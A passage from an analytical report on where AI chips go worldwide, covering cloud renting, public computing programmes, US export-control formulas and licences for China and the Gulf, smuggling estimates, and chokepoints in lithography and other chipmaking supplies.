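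Smaller buyers do get chips, however. Nvidia's sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in a year. Nvidia names partners in Armenia, India, Malaysia and Australia, among others, but doesn't disclose how many chips each has received. Its sales outside the hyperscale category are weaker evidence of where chips go. They made up $40 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, which *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) treats as evidence of broad demand. But the category includes American companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and some of their customers are hyperscalers that have run short.

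### Skills, software and the choice to rent

A large cluster needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one job and fix the cluster when some of them fail. Google and Amazon have enough of these engineers to also design their own chips and systems, which gives them a second source when Nvidia is sold out. Huang said that most companies lack the skills or the desire to assemble a system from separate parts. They buy complete systems from Nvidia, so they depend on the supplier with the longest queue.

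Huang was making a sales pitch, and a lack of skills is a weak explanation for why Germany, Japan and France have few AI chips, since they have run some of the world's most complicated computers for decades. Software doesn't put them at a disadvantage either, because Nvidia's tools work the same way there as in the United States. A lack of experienced staff is likely to matter more in countries that have never had a large cluster.

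Renting removes much of the reason to hire the staff or buy the chips. On the assumptions above, each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster costs about $2.70 per hour if it runs constantly, before interest, staff and profit. If its owner has work for it only a third of the time, the cost rises to nearly $8 per useful hour, because the chip loses value even when idle. A cloud company can fill the idle hours with other customers' work. For a firm that trains a model twice a year, renting is usually cheaper even if the cloud company makes a large profit.

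Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers rent chips too. When a German carmaker rents them, its demand may lead an American company to buy more chips for a data centre in Virginia or Finland, but Germany's stock of chips doesn't change.

Renting works less well in a shortage. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that its chips were fully in use at every cloud it supplies, so a customer without a long contract may have to wait. Some governments also dislike depending on foreign companies for something they consider essential. Egan found that even close American allies were calling for computing power that the United States doesn't control.

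### What public programmes have obtained

Several governments have tried to close the gap with public money, but the number of chips is small compared with the announcements. Germany's Jülich research centre opened JUPITER in 2025, a European public supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. JUPITER and Finland's LUMI, two of Europe's largest public machines, have about 36,000 chips between them. Nvidia counts 35 newly unveiled European supercomputers that use its chips, but some of them may be small or unfinished.

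The European Union's AI gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to support them. The sites are still only planned, so they add little or nothing to the present stock. At 2026 prices the fund would pay for little more than one site, so the plan depends heavily on private partners. The Commission was probably assuming cheaper chips. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has risen from about $18 billion for the generation that includes the H100 to $40 billion for Vera Rubin, although the newer chips also do far more computation.

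India's government chose to subsidise the rental of AI chips. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission had arranged for private companies to offer start-ups and researchers about 38,000 GPUs at reduced prices. The companies own the chips, which include H100s and weaker models, so the total amounts to fewer than 38,000 H100-equivalents. One advantage over a single public supercomputer is that the companies can rent idle chips to other customers.

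The most prominent project in Africa is private. Cassava Technologies, which Nvidia lists as a regional partner, announced in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and later another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even if Cassava completes the plan, the five countries together will have only about a seventh as many of its GPUs as the cluster priced above contains.

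JUPITER, LUMI and the Indian scheme have about 74,000 chips in total. These are 2025 counts and leave out many smaller systems, so the public total is higher by now. But AWS's latest order from Nvidia averages 83,000 chips a month for two years, and most of those will be much more powerful. Public programmes can give a country's researchers and start-ups reliable access to chips, but at their present size they hardly affect its share of the world's supply.

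### How far policy shapes the market

Tariff exemptions don't give American buyers of AI servers an advantage over German ones, though one could still argue that governments made this market and that the American lead owes a good deal to subsidies and cheap power. The United States has raised tariffs on many goods but spared most of the AI supply chain. Fortune (2026) cites a study in which about 69% of AI-related imports were on at least one exemption list. The exemptions only spared American buyers a cost their own government would otherwise have imposed. German buyers didn't face that cost either, because the EU charges no duty on servers.

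Tax policy gives American companies an advantage. Since 2025 they have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they install it. Compared with spreading the deduction equally over five years, this is worth about 3% of the purchase price, assuming a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate. Many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Together with cheaper power, these measures could make a cluster perhaps 10 to 20% cheaper to own in a favourable American state than in Germany. That difference is enough to influence where a company puts its next site, but far too small to explain why known American clusters had more than 16 times the computing power of the EU's in July 2025.

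When the United States cut off Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2024, that supply became available to other buyers. Epoch AI found that American chip designers absorbed it as they increased production. European and Japanese firms could also legally buy it, but they had few AI chips of their own to put it in.

The objection is stronger for the longer history. American cloud companies grew up in a large single market with abundant venture capital and a government that bought their services, and they had customers and cash before demand for AI chips took off. European companies had to expand across many languages and legal systems. Nobody can say how much of the present gap would remain without those differences, and policy contributed to most of them. Future policy could widen the gap deliberately. Egan recommends that Washington supply its partners with computing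 power below the frontier while keeping the most advanced training in the United States and among its closest allies.

Germany, Japan and France therefore show that a rich country can have few AI chips even when nobody refuses to sell to it. German and French companies lack large cloud or internet businesses, hundreds of millions of users and plenty of work for the chips. That explanation fits China less well, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have all three.

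## What chip export controls change, for China and for other countries

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can't freely buy the best AI chips, because American rules have required a licence to export them to China since October 2022. The rules define these chips by formula, so an exporter can usually tell from a chip's specifications whether it needs a licence.

### How the rules decide which chips to control

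The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and the format with the highest score counts. The rules also use performance density, which relates that score to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The density limit stops chip designers from getting around the cap on total performance by selling several small chips that each stay under the cap and together do the work of a large one.

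The H100 and the H20 show how the formulas work. Nvidia made the H20 for China, using the same die as the H100 but with reduced performance. The chips' speeds come from the Institute for Progress study *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
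| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |

Under the limits that took effect in November 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, a second category covers somewhat weaker chips that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 falls just outside both ranges, with a TPP 32 points too low for the first and a density 0.3 too low for the second. SemiAnalysis, which revealed the chip's specifications in 2023, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

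Neither formula accounts for memory. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from its memory, more than the H100 can. It does less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic but runs finished models about 20% faster, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. An H20 still counts as only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent.

### From the first rule to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if both the chip and its connection to other chips were fast. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold China the A800 and H800, which could do as much arithmetic as the A100 and H100.

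A year later the government dropped the connection test and added the density limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including the Gulf states. Officials would normally refuse applications for China. They would normally approve those for the added countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Dubai.

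The Biden administration's framework of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule, would have required a licence for sales almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including the Gulf states, India, Poland and Switzerland | A cap of 790 million TPP per country over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for approved companies |
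| Third | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost no sales |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced it. The caps therefore can't explain why India or Poland has few AI chips, although companies may have delayed some projects in early 2025 while waiting to see what would happen.

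In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, although the chip was below every published limit. By then, Chinese buyers had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US let sales resume in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chips, but in December 2025 he agreed to sales of the H200. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to export the H200 to China case by case. The chips also have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on them.

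### What reached China in 2026

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had bought their full allowance, the total would have been a million H100-equivalents, more than half of what China had at the end of 2025.

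China received very few of the Nvidia chips that the US had licensed for sale there. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. They picked up in the quarter that ended on 25 October, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

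Kress gave no reason, but China's own import policy is the most likely one. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At the same assumed price, the 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China, so either most of them still belonged to Nvidia or its suppliers, or the number is too high.

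IFP had not expected this outcome. In December 2025, it argued that Chinese firms would want large numbers of H200s because China made nothing as good. That demand may well have existed, but IFP gave too little weight to the possibility that Beijing would reject the H200 to protect China's own chipmakers.

### Rented chips and the defence bill

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese firms' ability to rent chips abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Officials will decide case by case whether to grant a licence.

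Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, added up across linked sites. Dividing by the H100's score gives about 760 H100s, which is low given that leading AI developers use hundreds of thousands. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

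The rule could affect a large share of China's computing power, since ChinaTalk estimated that about a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese firms were abroad. But it exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run. Presumably, ByteDance could keep using rented chips to recommend TikTok videos but would need a licence to train a large language model on the same servers. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about earlier rentals are open to challenge.

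The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will go on to China. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Microsoft data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore get chips without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

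Congress may soon write much of this into law. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

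The bill's AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Officials could still license the H200 case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access, which would strengthen the legal basis of the November rule. It also includes the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools.

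The Blackwell ban would hardly change what China receives now, because the US government already refuses those sales. It would mainly stop the president from approving Blackwell sales as part of a trade deal.

### The Gulf states

Gulf states have plenty of money, so the number of chips they can get depends largely on US licences. 35,000 B300s would cost about $1.5 billion at the price quoted earlier for a rack of 72. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, manages more than $300 billion.

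The United States has required licences for AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, mainly because officials feared that the chips, or access to them, would reach China. When President Trump visited the region in May 2025, the governments announced very large plans. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. Humain, a Saudi state company, planned to buy several hundred thousand over five years.

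The first licences were much smaller. Microsoft disclosed its own quantities in units of the older A100, converted here by rated speed.

| Buyer | Plan reported in May 2025 | Licensed between September and November 2025 | Already delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents | None yet under this licence |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Part of the 400,000 a year for American companies | About 19,000 H100-equivalents | About 7,000 H100-equivalents under earlier licences |
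| Humain | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents | None yet under this licence |

The UAE's 500,000 chips a year would come to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, at 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. The licences for G42 and Microsoft covered less than a tenth of one year's supply. G42 and Humain had to wait six months for their licences and accept security and reporting conditions. The Commerce Department keeps licence details confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the licensed chips are now in use.

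Data-centre capacity also limited how many chips the UAE could use. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, enough for roughly 70,000 chips at the ratio Nvidia gives for its Ohio campus, so the country couldn't have used 500,000 chips in 2025 whatever Washington had decided. But the licence was the tighter limit, because the chips it allowed G42 would have filled only about half of that first stage.

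### How many chips reach China illegally

Smuggling makes the controls less effective, and it is hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One starts from the chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing on the way to lawful buyers, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80%. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

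The second method starts from the Chinese market, where selling such chips is not illegal. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the estimated number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the results of both methods in a simulation and gave more weight to the first, because that method is based on specific cases.

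The agreement between the two is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on rates that nobody has observed. Two of the alleged cases also account for about nine tenths of the total, so one acquittal or one more large case could shift the estimate considerably.

An earlier study by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). Epoch AI's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000, but the two are not independent because Epoch AI took much of its market method from CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips, roughly half of them Blackwells. If that is right, Chinese buyers have obtained a substantial number of Blackwells, which the US government has never agreed to sell them.

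### How much of China's shortage the controls explain

China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 1.2 million came from legal imports and domestic production, and 660,000 from smuggling. The total would be 1.5 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.8 million with the high one. ChinaTalk's separate count of chips in China was 1.8 million.

One way to estimate how many chips the controls kept from China is to assume that its buyers would otherwise have kept their earlier share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other newly restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 13.2 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of the 20 million sold worldwide. A 20 to 25% share would have given China 2.6 to 3.3 million of them.

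China would probably also have had some chips of its own. It had made perhaps 800,000 H100-equivalents by then, most of them Huawei's, but its firms might have bought far fewer of them if Nvidia's chips had been freely available. The total would therefore have been between 2.6 million, counting no Chinese chips, and 4.1 million, counting all of them.

Chinese firms also invest much less than American ones, which suggests a lower figure for China's AI chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent made very roughly $50 billion of capital investments in 2025, about an eighth of the roughly $410 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made. The United States had around 14 million H100-equivalents, so the same ratio would give China about 1.8 million.

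| Assumption | China's stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Difference from the actual 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in proportion to capital spending | 1.8 million | About zero |
| 20% of Nvidia's sales, no Chinese-made chips | 2.6 million | 0.7 million more |
| 25% of Nvidia's sales, all Chinese-made chips as well | 4.1 million | 2.2 million more |

The first row probably understates the effect of the controls, because they also reduced spending. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it was investing less than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys fewer.

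The last row almost certainly overstates the controls' effect. China's earlier share included purchases by companies stocking up before the next round of controls, as well as sales to other countries. Even without controls, the American boom would probably have reduced China's share, as it did the EU's, though probably by less, because China's internet companies are much larger than Europe's.

It seems most plausible that China would have had roughly 2.5 to 3 million chips without controls. On that estimate, the controls reduced the number of chips China had by a quarter to a little over a third. This is a substantial loss, but it explains only a small part of the gap with the United States. Even in the most favourable case, with China having 4.1 million chips and every additional chip taken from American data centres, the gap would be only about a third smaller.

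The effect is likely to be larger for chips made in 2026, because the world's output is growing quickly and China can legally buy almost none of the best chips. IFP forecast that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much newly made computing power as China that year. It estimated that unlimited H200 sales would have cut this to 1.2 to 6.7 times, though IFP opposed the sales and its low figures are based on very heavy Chinese buying. Part of China's shortage in 2026 is also due to its own government, which blocked most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

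### If every chip control ended tomorrow

Suppose the United States dropped all its controls on AI chips overnight, including the remote-access rule and the Gulf licences, but Nvidia's output, company budgets and Chinese import policy stayed the same.

Without export controls, China would gain the most chips if its government allowed the purchases. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong might stay there, because Beijing, not Washington, is holding them back. Beijing might be more willing to allow Blackwells in, since no Chinese chip comes close to them. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent $25 billion a year on Blackwells, half of their 2025 capital spending, they could buy about 600,000 B300s a year in complete racks. Those would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or three quarters of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. But $25 billion is about 6% of Nvidia's current annual data-centre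 sales, so the American lead would shrink slowly.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would gain the most relative to what they have. Both could order the quantities announced in 2025, limited only by Nvidia's backlog and by how fast they can build and power the data centers.

Malaysia could gain or lose if the controls were removed. Local companies would no longer need a licence, but some of its data centres exist because Chinese firms can't import the chips they want. Without the controls, ByteDance would have less reason to rent in Johor, and new Chinese demand would probably move to sites in China. For Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, removing the controls would only undo a requirement that is a few weeks old.

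If the US lifted its chip export controls, Germany, Japan and France would gain nothing, because no US rule limits their purchases now. While supply is short, they might get slightly fewer chips, since Chinese and Gulf buyers would also be buying them. Russia and Iran would remain under wider sanctions that don't depend on the chip rules. Kenya and Peru can already buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and neither has a company that could pay for a large cluster.

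## What makes a supplier a chokepoint: lithography, other tools and materials

China's other source of AI chips is its own factories, and these depend on foreign machines and materials. For a few of them, only one company in the world has a product good enough. A supplier is a chokepoint if it passes four tests:

1. Chipmakers need the product.
2. Only one firm makes it, or a few firms do.
3. A buyer that loses access can't replace the product within years, either from another seller or by making its own.
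4. A government can actually stop the sale. It needs legal authority over the seller and some way of finding out where the goods end up.

A high market share is evidence only of the second.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea owes most to the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who called it "weaponized interdependence". They argue that companies looking for efficiency end up routing their business through a few hubs. Newcomers join the system that already has the most users, and whoever runs the hub learns more from its traffic than anyone else can. A government with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, or shut some of them out. Farrell and Newman call shutting users out the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, treats it all as a source of bargaining power based on position in a network.

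One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a service based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, and they had no comparable service to turn to. The United States had pressed for this, but the European Union gave the order because SWIFT is a Belgian company.

Farrell and Newman conclude that to cut another country off from a hub, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and also laws and agencies that let it order the cutoff. The US government had jurisdiction over American internet companies and could demand data from them, but it had no legal means of making them cut another country off. If the hubs are in several countries, those governments may have to act together.

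That last condition fits chipmaking tools well, but other parts of the theory fit them less well. SWIFT is valuable because nearly every bank uses it, whereas a lithography machine's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other companies own one. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, which make up much of what a chip factory buys.

### How a lithography machine prints a pattern

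A lithography machine shines light onto a patterned plate called a mask, and its optics shrink the image and project it onto a wafer coated with photoresist. Another machine develops the photoresist, which leaves parts of the wafer bare, and an etching tool cuts into those parts. A chipmaker repeats this for dozens of layers.

The smallest feature the machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

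Smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including the photoresist and the way the light strikes the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but its physical minimum is 0.25, and a realistic value is about 0.3.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.3 | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25 |
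|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

In a dense pattern of parallel lines, the smallest feature size is the width of one line, which equals the gap beside it. These widths don't match the names of chip generations, which are now only labels. For example, the finest wires in TSMC's "7-nanometre" chips are about 20 nm wide.

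The industry has made progress mostly by using light with shorter wavelengths. According to *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, by van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, the wavelength went from 436 nm to 365, 248 and 193 nm, and printable features shrank about a hundredfold over 35 years, counting the move to EUV. At 193 nm, ASML also improved resolution by increasing the numerical aperture, which can't exceed 1 with air between the lens and the wafer. In 2003 the company developed an immersion lithography machine, which keeps a thin layer of water there instead and eventually allowed a numerical aperture of 1.35.

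EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and uses mirrors, each with more than 100 precisely engineered layers. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. Less than 3% remains after ten reflections, so the source has to be extremely bright. A laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, which give off a burst of EUV light. ASML's latest commercial sources repeat this 60,000 times a second.

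Making the light bright enough took many years. ASML's first prototype in 2010 produced one watt, and chipmakers began using EUV in large-scale production only around 2019. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. This history is some of the best evidence of how long a newcomer might need, although a newcomer would already know that the method works.

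### Finer patterns from repeated exposures

A chipmaker without EUV can still print lines narrower than 43 nm by building up the pattern in stages. One method divides the lines among several masks. The factory prints every second line, etches those lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures lower the limit from 43 nm to about 21 nm, and three lower it to about 14 nm. In *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es attribute the industry's interest in EUV largely to the number of masks and passes that 193 nm light had come to require.

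The other common method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching. The factory prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. The remaining films form a pattern with twice as many lines. Repeating the procedure doubles the number again.

A small example shows why the first method ruins more dies. Suppose a chip has ten layers with lines 15 nm wide, close to the finest wiring in a 5-nanometre chip. An EUV machine can print each layer in one exposure, but an immersion machine needs three. Suppose also that each exposure, together with its coating, developing and etching, ruins 2% of the dies.

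| | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for ten layers | 10 | 30 |
| Dies that survive | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% | 0.98³⁰ = 55% |
| Exposures per wafer's worth of good dies | 10 ÷ 0.82 = 12 | 30 ÷ 0.55 = 55 |

The factory using immersion DUV needs three times as many exposures, but 4.5 times as many for each working die, because it also discards more dies. The 2% is an assumption, and a good factory would lower it with practice. But the example may understate immersion DUV's disadvantage, because the three sets of lines have to align to within a few nanometres, and any misalignment adds defects that a single exposure avoids.

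*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that less than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Lithography can't fully explain this gap, because TSMC got good yields on its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 using only immersion machines. Much of SMIC's trouble at that generation probably comes from less experience and restrictions on other tools. The lack of EUV matters more in later generations, which need more exposures. Goujon and colleagues expect SMIC to lose a significant share of its output to defects if it goes below 7 nanometres.

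### EUV and immersion DUV

EUV machines pass all four tests. ASML is the only maker, and it shipped 48 in 2025. Nikon, the Japanese company that once led the lithography market, gave up on EUV in 2008. None of the Chinese EUV projects sells a machine that a factory could use today. The Dutch government can enforce a ban easily because it deals with one company. The machines are also nearly impossible to smuggle, since each weighs more than 150 tons and needs ASML's engineers to install it.

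Whether a chipmaker needs EUV depends on the chip. EUV is essential for making chips as advanced as TSMC's latest generations at a reasonable cost, but Huawei sells AI chips that SMIC makes without it.

Immersion DUV lithography is essential to making advanced chips, with or without EUV. Even on a 3-nanometre chip, immersion machines do most of the patterning, and the factory uses EUV only for the finest layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*. A Chinese factory without EUV needs immersion machines for the finest layers as well. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, and the advanced models sold for about $82.5 million on average.

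ASML claims about 90% of this market, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion*. The rest belongs to Nikon, which has sold very few machines lately. It delivered 11 machines that use 193 nm light, counting both immersion and dry models, in the year to March 2024, and Tom's Hardware cites company figures showing none in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year. Nikon hopes to recover. Its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) describes requests from several major chipmakers about its current immersion model, and the company plans to launch a new one in its 2028 fiscal year.

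*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues that Nikon's immersion machines are already as good as ASML's but that advanced factories still won't adopt them. It says ASML is protected by its control over the specifications that a factory's machines must meet, and by data from machines already in use, which help ASML improve its next model. The author opposes a full cut-off and has an interest in making a newcomer's task look hard. But Nikon has designed its new model to work alongside ASML's machines, which suggests that it also sees compatibility as an obstacle.

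If the engineer is right, a Chinese company that builds a working immersion machine will still need years of work before a chipmaker relies on it. But if Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's machines, they have a much stronger reason than Intel or Samsung to put up with a worse one, so Nikon's failure to compete with ASML is weak evidence about how a Chinese machine would do.

Immersion DUV therefore meets the tests less fully than EUV. The Dutch and Japanese governments would both have to agree to stop sales, because if only the Dutch did, Nikon could take some of the orders. And @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 immersion machines are already operating in China, more than ASML now ships worldwide in two and a half years. A ban on new sales alone wouldn't stop these machines, and ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

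A supplier's share of the whole lithography market is a poor guide to whether it is a chokepoint. TrendForce (2025) gave ASML 94% for 2024, while Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts its share at about 83%. ASML's share is lower still by number of machines. It sold 327 systems in 2025, somewhat over half of the 570 that Nikon's *Financial Results for the year ended March 31, 2026* (2026) gives as that year's world market. That total includes many cheap machines for simple layers, which buyers can get from Canon or Nikon. ASML's power comes from the two kinds of machine for which buyers have little or no choice of supplier.

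### The rest of the factory

The same tests give quite different results for the other things an advanced chip factory buys. The shares for materials and inspection tools in this table are round figures.

| Product | Main suppliers | Chinese alternatives in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | Under development | Passes all four tests |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, about 90%; Nikon (Japan) | Under development or in trials | Passes for new machines, but China already has hundreds |
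| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan), 91%; Screen (Japan) | Kingsemi, mainly for older chips | Passes all four on advanced lines |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC and Piotech, already in wide use | Increasingly replaceable |
| Inspection machines | KLA (US), over half; Lasertec (Japan) for EUV masks | Several small firms, weak on advanced chips | Passes on advanced lines |
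| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan), around 90% | Small quantities for immersion DUV | Hard to replace, but hard to police |
| Mask blanks | Hoya and AGC (Japan), nearly all of those for EUV | Mainly for older chips | Hard to replace, but hard to police |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), about half; Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms | Several firms, in large volumes | Too many makers, and increasingly replaceable |
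| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 85%; Micron (US), about 15% | CXMT, not yet proven | Passes for now |

Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for coating and developing machines in 2025, according to the investor-data site Envalith. That is about as high as ASML's share in immersion DUV, though Tokyo Electron's machines get less attention. A factory normally connects one of them directly to each lithography machine, which is of little use without it. LP Information's *Global Semiconductor Process Equipment (SPE) Market Growth 2025-2031* names Screen as the other leading maker and lists China's Kingsemi among the smaller ones. Tokyo Electron and Screen are both Japanese, so the Japanese government could close off most of the market by itself.

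Repeated exposures strengthen this position. In the worked example, the factory coats and develops each wafer 30 times instead of 10. A chipmaker that loses access to EUV depends more on nearly every other tool in its factory.

#### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies have advanced furthest in etching and deposition. Naura, based in Beijing, sells almost every kind of chipmaking machine except lithography. In the last quarter of 2025 it overtook Tokyo Electron and KLA to become the third-largest supplier in China outside lithography, according to Goujon and colleagues. They found that sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers fell by an average of 3% a year over seven quarters, while sales by the five leading Chinese toolmakers grew 36% a year.

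The comparison starts in mid-2024, when Chinese factories had been rushing to buy foreign tools, so it makes the foreign firms' later sales look weaker. Sales figures also don't separate machines for advanced chips from those for the simpler chips in cars and appliances. YMTC's recovery with largely Chinese tools is stronger evidence, because its storage chips stack memory cells in many layers and need very demanding etching and deposition.

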